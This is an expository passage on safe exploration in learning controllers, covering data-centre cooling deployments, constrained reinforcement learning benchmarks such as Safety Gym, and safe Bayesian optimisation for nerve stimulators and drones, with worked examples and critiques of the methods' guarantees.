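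Data were also scarce. A plant measured every five minutes produces only about 300 samples a day, and the managers expected the new controller to match the old one within weeks. The older records came from a rule-based controller that seldom varied its settings, so networks trained on them often based their predictions only on the other measurements. Their average error was still low, so the team tested the networks by changing one setting at a time and checking that the prediction moved in the right direction. The team eventually trained only on data from the learning controller, although they had about ten times as much from the old one.

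### Learning from logs, and newer deployments

More recently, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid experiments on the live plant. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they trained policies for two server rooms from 15 and 20 months of operating logs. Their method keeps the policy close to the logged actions and builds some physics into its model. These features and the much longer records may explain why logs were enough here when they had worked poorly for Luo and colleagues.

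The first use of a new policy is still an experiment, even if the policy itself doesn't explore. The operator of the data centre, a commercial site in China, limited the risk by at first letting the policy control only 4 of the 10 or 11 units in each room, then 6, then all of them. PID controllers ran the units that the policy didn't yet control. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024, and Zhan and colleagues report no breach of the 25°C limit in the cold aisles.

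By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a breach is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5 breaches per thousand hours, or about 13 a year. The record is encouraging evidence about ordinary operation but very weak evidence about rare faults. Learning from logs does not guarantee safety either. On a test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C, two learned controllers tested for comparison, one of them a standard offline method, let the air exceed the limit.

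Other operators have turned to simulators. *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports lower energy and water use in Meta's data centres. Zhang and colleagues train and test policies on a digital twin, a simulation updated with measurements from the real plant. They cite an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

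One recent deployment is in liquid-cooled racks of AI chips, whose power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. Phaidra (2026), which sells cooling control, says conventional controllers respond to such a jump three to five minutes late because they react only once the coolant warms. Its reinforcement learning agent monitors the racks' power use and responds in under ten seconds. In tests on working systems, the agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80% compared with a well-tuned PID controller, and the cloud company CoreWeave is now extending it across its liquid-cooled machines. These are Phaidra's own figures, and the company doesn't explain in its announcement how much the agent experiments on live equipment.

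### What the savings were measured against

Weather and server load can change a plant's energy use more than a new controller does, so any claimed saving depends on the comparison. In the fairest comparison, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the old and new controllers for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. The savings were 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use complex, even though the old controllers had been retuned beforehand, which made them harder to improve on. However, both tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller on hot days with heavy loads, so the saving over a whole year could be lower.

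Lazic and colleagues compared single days under their controller with a week under PID control. Their controller cut costs by 6% when it had the same kind of temperature target as the PID system, and by about 9% when it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. PID control was cheaper when the water was cold and the load was light. The researchers say a precise figure would need longer tests.

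The 14 to 21% improvement that Zhan and colleagues report is harder to interpret. The PID figures come from two days in May, while some of the runs compared with them took place between September and November. A comparison of consecutive fortnights in summer does support the direction of the result. But the measure covers only the air handling units' electricity, and the policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves wider, which could shift some of the cooling load to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the water pumps or the incoming water temperature, but did not report the chillers' electricity use. In the larger room, the units used about 7 kilowatts less, roughly 1% of the around 600 kilowatts that the servers drew.

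Savings calculated without a live test are even weaker evidence. The 4.09% saving that Zhang and colleagues report comes from the digital twin, whose predictions of total cooling power were off by 1.86% on average. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2026 analysis of a year's records, estimates the recoverable energy at one site at between 13.4 and 82.1 megawatt-hours, depending on how strictly the hypothetical changes are screened. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported double-digit savings are not always comparable and may not carry over to other sites. A saving of around a tenth looks achievable, but the best evidence for it comes from plants that cool ordinary buildings.

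### Why there was time to recover

The rate at which a room warms is the rate at which heat builds up in it, divided by the heat needed to warm it by one degree. For example, a hypothetical server room produces 600 kilowatts of heat and needs 30 megajoules to warm by 1°C, counting the air, racks and other metal. If an exploratory change cuts the cooling by 5%, 30 kilowatts of heat stay in the room, which takes about 17 minutes to warm by one degree. If the room starts 5 degrees below its limit, the controller has more than 80 minutes to detect and reverse the change.

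If the chilled-water pump fails and cooling stops, all 600 kilowatts of heat stay in the room, which reaches its limit in just over four minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes might not act at all in that time. The slow heating that protected these experiments therefore depended partly on keeping the changes small, and the room would heat much faster in a serious fault.

Handing over to the old controller wouldn't help much either, because it needs the same pump. The room would need a standby pump or a way to shut down servers quickly. A model fitted to three hours of normal operation would also keep predicting that opening the valve wider brings more cooling. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that rare conditions may call for further exploration, but nobody would want to explore during a pump failure.

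In normal operation, the plants could also recover from small errors, since a slightly warm aisle cools down again once the old settings return. Wear on a chiller is permanent, which is why there were limits on step size and switching. At the commercial sites, an operator could switch the learning controller off at any time. The system also went back to the old controller automatically if a violation exceeded the tolerance or no permitted action remained, and a person then had to switch the learning controller back on.

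All of this depends on the sensors. Lazic and colleagues used the median of each local group of sensors, so that one faulty reading would do little harm. In one of Luo and colleagues' plants, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, where the temperature limit was 45°F. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still satisfy the limit. This saves energy if the main sensor is right, but if that sensor reads low, the water is too warm and no violation appears in the records.

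With better control, operators may also be tempted to give up some of their safety margin. Phaidra says many operators overcool their equipment as a buffer against sudden heat, and it promotes its agent partly as a way to run cooling water warmer. In the invented room, a margin halved to 2.5 degrees would be used up about two minutes after a pump failure.

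## Simulated robots that learn under a limit on accidents

The engineers at the cooling plants wrote down a safe range for each setting before learning began. This is much harder for a walking robot or a car in traffic, because whether a movement is dangerous depends on the machine's surroundings. Many researchers have therefore studied learners that receive a signal whenever something unsafe happens and have a limit on how much unsafe behavior is allowed. They do most of this work in simulators, where collisions hurt nobody and researchers can count every one.

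### A reward and a budget

The standard way to state the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and a probability for each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget d:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

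Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is the expected total reward in an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and J_c(π) is the expected total cost. If the number of states is finite and all the probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best policy. A robot that learns from experience doesn't have these probabilities, and its states are usually continuous.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of cost would be simpler, but as with the boiler, the robot would learn from the penalty only after accidents had happened. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers cannot work out the right penalty beforehand, and that the robot may learn nothing if the penalty is too large.

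A fixed penalty on cost can also fail to lead a robot to the best policy. In an invented example, a delivery robot has a fast route that earns 10 points with a cost of 40 units, and a careful route that earns 4 points with a cost of 10. If the average cost can be at most 25, the best policy takes each route half the time and averages 7 points. But when the penalty is below 0.2 points per unit of cost, the fast route always scores higher, and when it is above 0.2, the careful route does. At exactly 0.2 the routes tie, so the robot has no reason to prefer an even split.

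A limit on accidents protects only against the events that the cost function counts. In one group of Ray and colleagues' simulated tasks, a fragile vase stands in the robot's area, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost. Critics of constrained learning say that it merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward function. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not hit a person" carries over from one task to another better than a reward does.

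### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but let it change during training. They combine the reward and the constraint in one expression, with a multiplier λ that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The aim is to find the policy with the highest L when λ is chosen to make L as small as possible. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ can make L as low as we like, and that policy can't be the solution. If a policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_r. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those within budget.

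In practice the learner alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy by an ordinary reinforcement learning method, using the reward minus λ times the cost. Then it moves λ a small distance in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a step of size η in the downhill direction adds η(J_c − d). Since λ can't be negative, the update is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

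J_c is now the average cost in the latest batch of episodes. The penalty λ rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. Like the integral term in a PID controller, λ depends only on past errors. Some later methods add the proportional and derivative terms to damp the resulting swings.

In an invented example, the budget is 25 units of cost per episode, the observed cost is 60 and the step size η is 0.01. Each update then raises the penalty weight λ by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35. If λ starts at 0 and the robot's behaviour changes only when λ reaches 1.4, this takes four updates. With 30 episodes per update, the robot runs 120 episodes and may incur 7,200 units of cost, against a budget of 3,000.

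The cost would probably start to fall before λ reached 1.4, but the total excess would still be 4,200. Each update adds η times the batch's average excess to λ, so λ can rise from 0 to 1.4 only after those averages add up to 1.4 / 0.01 = 140. At 30 episodes per batch, that is 4,200 units, however many updates it takes. If λ then stays at 1.4, the robot never makes up for the excess. Raising η to 0.04 would cut the excess to 1,050, but chance differences between batches would then change λ four times as much. Starting λ at 1.4 would avoid the excess, but the designers would have to know the right value already.

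### A limited step inside an approximate constraint

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that repeats three steps and is meant to keep every policy close to its accident limit throughout training.

1. It runs the current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. From these records it estimates how the expected reward and cost would change if the policy chose its actions differently.
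3. Among the policies close to the current one, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the budget.

"Close" means that the average KL divergence, a measure of how differently two policies choose their actions, is at most δ. CPO needs this limit because its predictions use the states that the old policy visited. A very different policy would visit other states, where the predictions could be badly wrong. CPO also recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so it has no multiplier that must rise slowly from zero.

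The predictions are still approximate, so a new policy can go over budget. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from taking one action under the new policy instead of the old. With illustrative values of γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an overshoot of 140. But if no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound gives no useful limit here. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that is guaranteed to stay within budget, but its steps would be too small to be practical. CPO approximates this update, and it enforced the constraints successfully in their own experiments with simulated robots.

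### Safety Gym

Two years later CPO did much worse on a harder set of tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the tasks, describes the goal as algorithms that are safe even while learning, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues built the tasks around three robots: Point, which turns and drives on flat ground; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot had to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, it also had to avoid danger zones, vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The layout changed at random in every episode, so a robot couldn't succeed by memorising a path.

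Every step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the cost. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo for ten times as long. Ray and colleagues compared two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks that had a cost, as multiples of PPO's scores.

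| Algorithm | Reward of final policy | Final policy's cost above the limit | Cost per step over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit, but CPO missed it on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's misses to errors in its approximations and note that the result contradicts the earlier paper on CPO. Achiam worked on both papers, so bias against CPO probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the researchers tuned each kind of algorithm by hand, ran each one only three times per task, and left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO experiments had used.

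The Lagrangian methods also lost most of the reward, and a robot that achieves almost nothing can easily stay within a limit on accidents. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward on average and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of PPO's, although the unconstrained algorithms had learned to control the same robot.

### Final cost and training cost

The last two columns of the table measure different things. The final policy's cost is enough to judge a robot that trains in a simulator, but not one that learns in the real world. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps.

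Suppose two robots each train for 10,000 episodes and end with the same policy, which incurs 20 units of cost per episode. The first robot incurs 20 units per episode from the start, while the second incurs 200 for the first 1,000 episodes and 20 after that. Their totals are 200,000 and 380,000 units, but a test of the final policies wouldn't show this difference. The cost rate, which is the average over all of training, does show it. In a long enough run, though, a terrible start barely changes the average, and a run that alternates between safe and reckless behavior can have the same rate as a steady one.

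The limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode was generous, since a learner that kept exactly to it for 10,000 episodes would still record 250,000 unsafe steps. The algorithms in this comparison also discard each batch of experience after learning from it. Ray and colleagues point out that such learners have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, and suggest that learners with a memory or a model of the world might do better.

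### Two methods from 2026

Methods that store past experience can learn from the same accident many times. But they usually explore with a different policy from the one they are learning, and a limit on the learned policy doesn't automatically apply to the exploring one. They also tend to underestimate the risk of accidents, because training favours actions that seem safe, and some seem safe only because of errors in the estimates.

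*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses both problems with an algorithm called COX-Q. The algorithm explores by shifting the learned policy's action towards actions that might earn more reward. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, it allows only shifts that it predicts won't raise the cost or lower the reward. If the predicted cost is under the limit, it shortens any shift that would push the cost over. For example, if the predicted cost is 4, the limit is 5 and each unit of shift adds 2, the largest permitted shift is half a unit. COX-Q also reduces the maximum shift when recent costs have been too high. To correct the underestimation, it uses several neural networks to predict a range of possible costs and discards the lowest predictions.

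COX-Q worked well where the robot received frequent information about cost. In tasks where walking robots had to stay below a speed limit, it kept the training cost near or below the limit of 5 per episode, especially after the early phase. It worked less well in navigation tasks from the Safety Gym family, where costs were rare. It underestimated the cost early in training and exceeded the limit of 10, and controlling the exploration made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that estimating the cost is the main obstacle when costs are rare. This is a serious limitation because accidents are rare in most real applications.

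The researchers also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, on overtaking and on two kinds of junction without traffic lights. They trained each method once per scenario for 512,000 steps, then tested it on 2,000 drives. The table shows total collisions and drives that left the road across the three scenarios.

| Method | Accidents in training | Accidents in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
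|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (discards old experience) | 14,179 | 918 | 0 |
| SACLag (Lagrangian with stored experience) | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL (adds cautious cost estimates) | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC (explores without a cost limit) | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q had fewer than half as many training accidents as ORAC, the most similar method. CAL had the fewest training accidents in every scenario, but nearly twice as many accidents as COX-Q in the tests. If all accidents count equally, COX-Q's lower accident rate in the tests would offset its 624 additional training accidents, compared with CAL, after about 33,000 drives. With only one training run per scenario, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

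Every method went well over the limit. Li and colleagues set it at 0.01 with a cost of 10 per accident, which allows roughly one accident in 1,000 drives, and COX-Q had 23. They chose such a low limit so that the learner would always be over it and have to balance reward against cost.

*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) requires each update only to make an unsafe policy somewhat safer. Many other constrained learning methods try to bring the policy inside the limit in a single update, even early in training, when there is little information about where the limit lies. SafeMPO first calculates improved action probabilities that are guaranteed to be closer to the safe set, then trains a neural network to copy them. The researchers report that this makes early training more stable and that even a simple version matches or beats highly tuned competing methods. They prove that the process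 converges to the safe set, which is a weaker guarantee than staying inside it.

### Keeping every policy within the limit

Two theoretical results from late 2026 do cover the policies used during learning. Both require a policy already known to be safe by some margin.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiple of the logarithm of the safety margin to the reward. As the margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which pushes the policy back from the boundary. The algorithm uses a cautious estimate of the margin and keeps each update small enough to use up at most half of it. As a result, with high probability, every policy it runs stays within the limits, including the slightly altered policies it tries in order to find a direction of improvement.

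Besides the safe starting policy, the proof assumes a known bound on how sharply safety can change with the policy's parameters. It also assumes that near the boundary there is always some change to the policy that improves all the endangered constraints at once. The amount of data required is large, and halving the remaining shortfall in reward multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by about 64 and the bound on the number of human judgements by about 256.

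The researchers tested the algorithm on a six-state problem and on a small language model with eight adjustable parameters, but not on robots. In the six-state problem, 66.6% of the policies from a Lagrangian-type method broke a limit when the feedback had little noise, and 68.9% did when it had more. None of the new algorithm's policies broke a limit, but it finished with a lower reward. On the language model, the new algorithm raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 with no unsafe policies. The Lagrangian-type method reached 2.94, but an estimated 43.5% of its policies were over the limit.

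In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) assume a finite number of states and a safe policy with known costs. Before each episode, their algorithm calculates the highest plausible cost of a new policy. It then chooses at random between the safe policy and the new one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the safe policy's cost is 10 and the new policy's cost could be as high as 60. The algorithm runs the safe policy with probability (60 − 25) / (60 − 10) = 0.7, because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25. If more data lower the highest plausible cost to 30, that probability falls to 0.25.

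With high probability, this gives zero violation in every episode, but the paper's definition of violation averages over the random choice. In the example, the learner may therefore spend 30% of its episodes running a policy whose cost is more than twice the limit. If the learner knows the safe policy but not its costs, it can measure them first and keep the same guarantee. If it knows no safe policy, it can still find one, but only by allowing a limited total amount of violation. A known cautious policy is also central to SOOPER, the method by Wendl and colleagues described later with the model race car.

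### Rare disasters under an average limit

Even the two proofs limit only the expected cost. In Safety Gym, a robot could complete 39 episodes without an unsafe step, spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a danger zone, and still satisfy the constraint, because its average cost per episode would be exactly 25. Even if designers assign higher costs to worse accidents, a limit on the average still allows one very bad episode if the others have low enough costs.

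One alternative is to limit the probability of a bad episode. A rule that at most 1% of episodes may have a total cost above 100 would reject this robot, because 2.5% of its episodes are bad. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability that a system ever leaves its safe set, and prove that this offers a better trade-off between reward and safety than a limit on total cost. Training under a probability limit is harder because there is no ready formula for how the probability changes with the policy. They derive one, and a second version whose estimates vary less. But a limit on probability does not account for how bad the worst episodes are.

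Conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes (for example, the worst 5%), does take account of it. For the robot above, the worst 5% means two episodes in forty, one costing 1,000 and one costing nothing, so the conditional value at risk is 500. A limit of 25 on this figure would rule the robot out.

Tail risk is hard to estimate. If one episode in forty is a disaster, a batch of 30 episodes contains no disaster about 47% of the time. A learner that relied only on the latest batch would then estimate the tail risk as zero, and a Lagrangian method would lower its penalty. Stored experience helps, but only once it includes some disasters. In the navigation tasks, COX-Q used a tail average of its predicted costs but still went over the limit early in training.

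Designers can also apply the limit at every step or in every state, so that a robot can't offset a bad moment with many good ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a learner for such constraints in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*. But when almost no violations are permitted, the learner may stop doing the task. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) find in *SB-TRPO* that existing methods that learn without a model of the world often either fail to get violations close to zero or become too conservative. In their own method, each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest reduction in violations available at that point, and uses any remaining room to increase the reward. This should help a robot become safer while continuing to do its task, but a robot that starts out unsafe will still have accidents until violations come down.

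## Nerve stimulators tuned by small steps from known safe settings

A patient with a nerve stimulator needs every setting tried to be tolerable, so a limit on the average number of accidents is little use. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, is designed to meet this requirement. It starts from a setting known to be safe and tries others only when its measurements indicate that they are safe too, given some assumptions about how smoothly effects change between settings. Researchers have tried the approach on a drone and on a patient with a spinal cord injury. The adaptive brain stimulators that doctors now prescribe also adjust themselves, but they learn much less than the word "adaptive" suggests.

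### Why each patient needs trial and error

A stimulator sends electrical pulses through electrodes placed in the brain or next to the spinal cord. Doctors have to choose which contacts on the electrode to use, how strong the pulses should be and how often they should come. The same setting can help one patient and hurt another, and doctors can't work out the best one beforehand. In Parkinson's disease, results depend heavily on how the settings are adjusted after surgery. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes this adjustment as a complex, repeated balancing of benefit against side effects. Too little stimulation leaves the patient slow and stiff, while too much can cause slurred speech and other problems. In spinal cord stimulation, a bad setting is often painful and can set back the patient's rehabilitation.

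There are too many settings to try them all. If each of 32 contacts can be positive, negative or off, there are 3³², or nearly two quadrillion, combinations, not counting the choices of strength and frequency.

### Gaussian processes

SafeOpt predicts the results of untried settings from the results of those it has tried, using a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives each possible setting a predicted result and a standard deviation. It assumes that similar settings have similar results. A formula called the kernel specifies how strongly the results at two settings are correlated, and a number called the length scale controls how quickly that correlation falls as the difference between the settings grows.

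The arithmetic is simple after a single exact measurement. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation s at every setting, and the first test gives the result y. For another setting, whose result has correlation ρ with the tested one:

prediction = ρy, standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²)

Suppose an invented patient's comfort margin is the number of points by which comfort exceeds the lowest acceptable level. Let s be 4, and suppose a test at 2 milliamps (mA) gives a margin of 4. If the correlation between the margins at 2 and 2.5 mA is 0.9, the model predicts a margin of 3.6 at 2.5 mA, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the correlation between the margins at 2 and 5 mA is only 0.1, the model predicts a margin of 0.4 at 5 mA and the standard deviation is still almost 4, so the test gives almost no information about comfort at 5 mA.

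With several noisy measurements, the prediction for a setting x becomes k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, where y lists the results so far, k(x) lists the covariances between x and the tested settings, K holds the covariances among the tested settings, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is still a weighted sum of past results, with more weight on settings similar to x.

### SafeOpt step by step

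In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) assume that at least one safe setting is known at the start, and that there is a known limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the result can change between settings. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, then repeats five steps.

1. For every setting, it calculates a confidence interval, which is the Gaussian process's prediction plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so an interval never gets wider.
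2. It enlarges the safe set. From the lower end of the interval at each safe setting, it subtracts L times the distance to a new setting. If the answer is still at or above the safety threshold, the new setting joins the safe set.
3. It marks the safe settings that may be the best, meaning those whose upper end is at least as high as every safe setting's lower end.
4. It marks the safe settings that may enlarge the safe set. These are the ones where a result as good as the upper end would let in at least one new setting.
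5. It tries whichever marked setting has the widest interval and updates the Gaussian process with the result.

Without the fourth step, the search can get stuck. In simulations, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tried the most promising safe setting. The simpler rule sometimes skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set and so never found the better ones beyond them.

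Suppose that, after a few tests on the invented patient, the comfort margin at 2 mA is at least 3, and the doctors assume that it falls by at most 2 per mA. At 3.5 mA the margin is then at least 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, so SafeOpt may try 3.5 mA but nothing stronger. If tests there show a margin of at least 1, the limit rises to 4 mA. But if the margin can really fall by 4 per mA, it may be 3 − 4 × 1.5 = −3 at 3.5 mA, and a setting that SafeOpt classed as safe would then hurt the patient. A wrong assumption is likely to cause harm early, because SafeOpt favors uncertain settings, and the most uncertain ones tend to lie at the edge of the safe set.

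If all the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ every test in the whole run is safe, where the user chooses δ. After enough tests, SafeOpt also finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can reach safely. It may never reach a better one, such as an excellent electrode pattern whose neighbours are all painful. The theory also assumes that a test leaves the patient unchanged, so it does not address the problem of irreversible steps that Moldovan and Abbeel studied.

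### Tests on a patient and a drone

Sui and colleagues first tried SafeOpt on recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. An ordinary search algorithm soon violated the safety threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable settings. The threshold was a minimum muscle response, so the experiment didn't measure pain directly.

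The test on a person came three years later, in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018). The paper introduced StageOpt, which first expands the set of settings known to be safe as far as it can, then looks for the most effective setting in that set. The first stage deals only with safety, so researchers need only ask the patient about comfort.

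The researchers used StageOpt with one patient paralysed in all four limbs, who did 564 gripping trials over ten weeks with a 32-channel electrode. The algorithm chose the electrode patterns and learned their value from comparisons between them. For each pattern, the researchers tried every frequency and strength in a narrow range. StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern, and the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns were clearly better than the physicians' own best choice.

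These results are encouraging, but they come from one patient. By the rule of three, 564 trials with no unsafe outcome are compatible with a true unsafe rate as high as about 1 in 190, even if we treat the trials as independent. The narrow range of strengths probably prevented some harm regardless of the algorithm. The comparison with the physicians is also uncertain because, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, StageOpt assumes that the patient doesn't change. If ten weeks of practice improved the patient's grip, later patterns would have looked better than they were.

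Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause ran a more tightly controlled test on a small drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They tuned two of its controller gains. In each experiment the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways, and the score depended on its errors and on how hard it had to steer. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, including some certain to cause a crash. The researchers gave it a stable but poor pair to start from. They set a minimum score as the safety threshold, reasoning that an unstable drone scores badly.

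The algorithm kept its first three tests close together, then took larger steps and finally concentrated on the best region. In 30 experiments it tried no pair below the threshold, and the final controller was fast and smooth. An ordinary optimiser would have begun with the pair whose performance was most uncertain, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

Berkenkamp and colleagues had simplified SafeOpt in two ways. They dropped the limit L, since it was one more number to tune, and instead classed a setting as safe if the lower end of its own confidence interval was above the threshold. They also fixed the interval at two standard deviations either side of the predicted value. A follow-up paper, Berkenkamp (2016), extended the theory to several safety limits, so a good score no longer has to be treated as a sign of safety.

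### A guarantee that depends on an unknowable number

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they knew of set the width of the confidence interval by a rule of thumb, typically two, three or four standard deviations. The safety proof doesn't cover widths chosen this way.

The original proof requires an interval far too wide to use. It extends √(2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)) standard deviations on either side, where t is the number of the test, γ measures how much the tests could reveal, and B bounds the complexity of the unknown function. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the second term alone makes this 171 standard deviations at the first test, so no new setting would ever qualify.

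Newer formulas are much tighter, and Fiedler and colleagues show that SafeOpt can run with one of them. But these formulas still require B, an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which grows as the function becomes larger or bumpier, relative to the kernel. The newer formulas add B to the multiplier, so a bound of 10 makes the interval more than ten standard deviations wide on each side.

Doctors cannot get this bound from data alone. However many settings they have tested, comfort might drop sharply between two of them, and a narrower drop means a larger norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm and found no way to derive an upper bound from realistic engineering knowledge. The general expressions can give lower bounds, but these don't help with safety.

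They measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions whose true norm was 10. Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times on each function, with 20 tests per run.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe test, average | Runs with an unsafe test, worst function | Final performance, best possible = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
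| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The rule of thumb that worked for the drone failed in about 4% of runs on average, but in more than a quarter of the runs on the worst function. A developer who tried it on a few easy problems could well conclude that it was safe. Choosing a very high bound to be careful is also a poor solution, because many runs then never start. This happened in nearly a third of runs with the correct bound and in more than two-thirds with twice that bound.

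### The repair and what it costs

The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization). It separates the safety check from the Gaussian process. After a test with the result y, a new setting joins the safe set if

y − E − L × distance ≥ safety threshold

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If the invented patient reports a comfort margin of 4 at 2 mA and the report can be wrong by at most 1, the true margin is at least 3. With L = 2, the algorithm may again go up to 3.5 mA. The Gaussian process only chooses which of the permitted settings to try next, so a poor model can waste tests but can't make them unsafe. If E and L are correct, no test is ever unsafe, and the guarantee involves no probability at all.

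LoSBO still needs the right slope. If comfort can fall by 4 per mA, LoSBO hurts the patient at 3.5 mA just as SafeOpt does. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody could do with a real patient. The zeros in the last row, like those for SafeOpt with the correct norm, therefore show only that each method works when its assumptions hold.

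LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they saw none. With a Gaussian process, ten tests at the same setting narrow the confidence interval, but averaging doesn't help LoSBO because it subtracts the full error E from every reading. This is a handicap when the measurement is a patient's opinion, which has no obvious maximum error.

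Researchers disagree about whether a function's slope is easier to know than its norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter account of the work, suggests deriving the slope from physics or a detailed simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge each case. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating the slope is about as hard as estimating the norm. Its algorithm estimates the norm from data, as does the one in *PACSBO* (2024), and both come with statistical guarantees. Any such estimate must still assume something about how the function behaves between the tests.

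The slope has a practical advantage because a doctor can understand what it means and guess how much worse the stimulation could feel if the current rose by half a milliamp. That guess could be badly wrong, because a nerve fibre fires only when stimulation reaches its threshold. A small increase that activates a new group of fibres might change the sensation abruptly.

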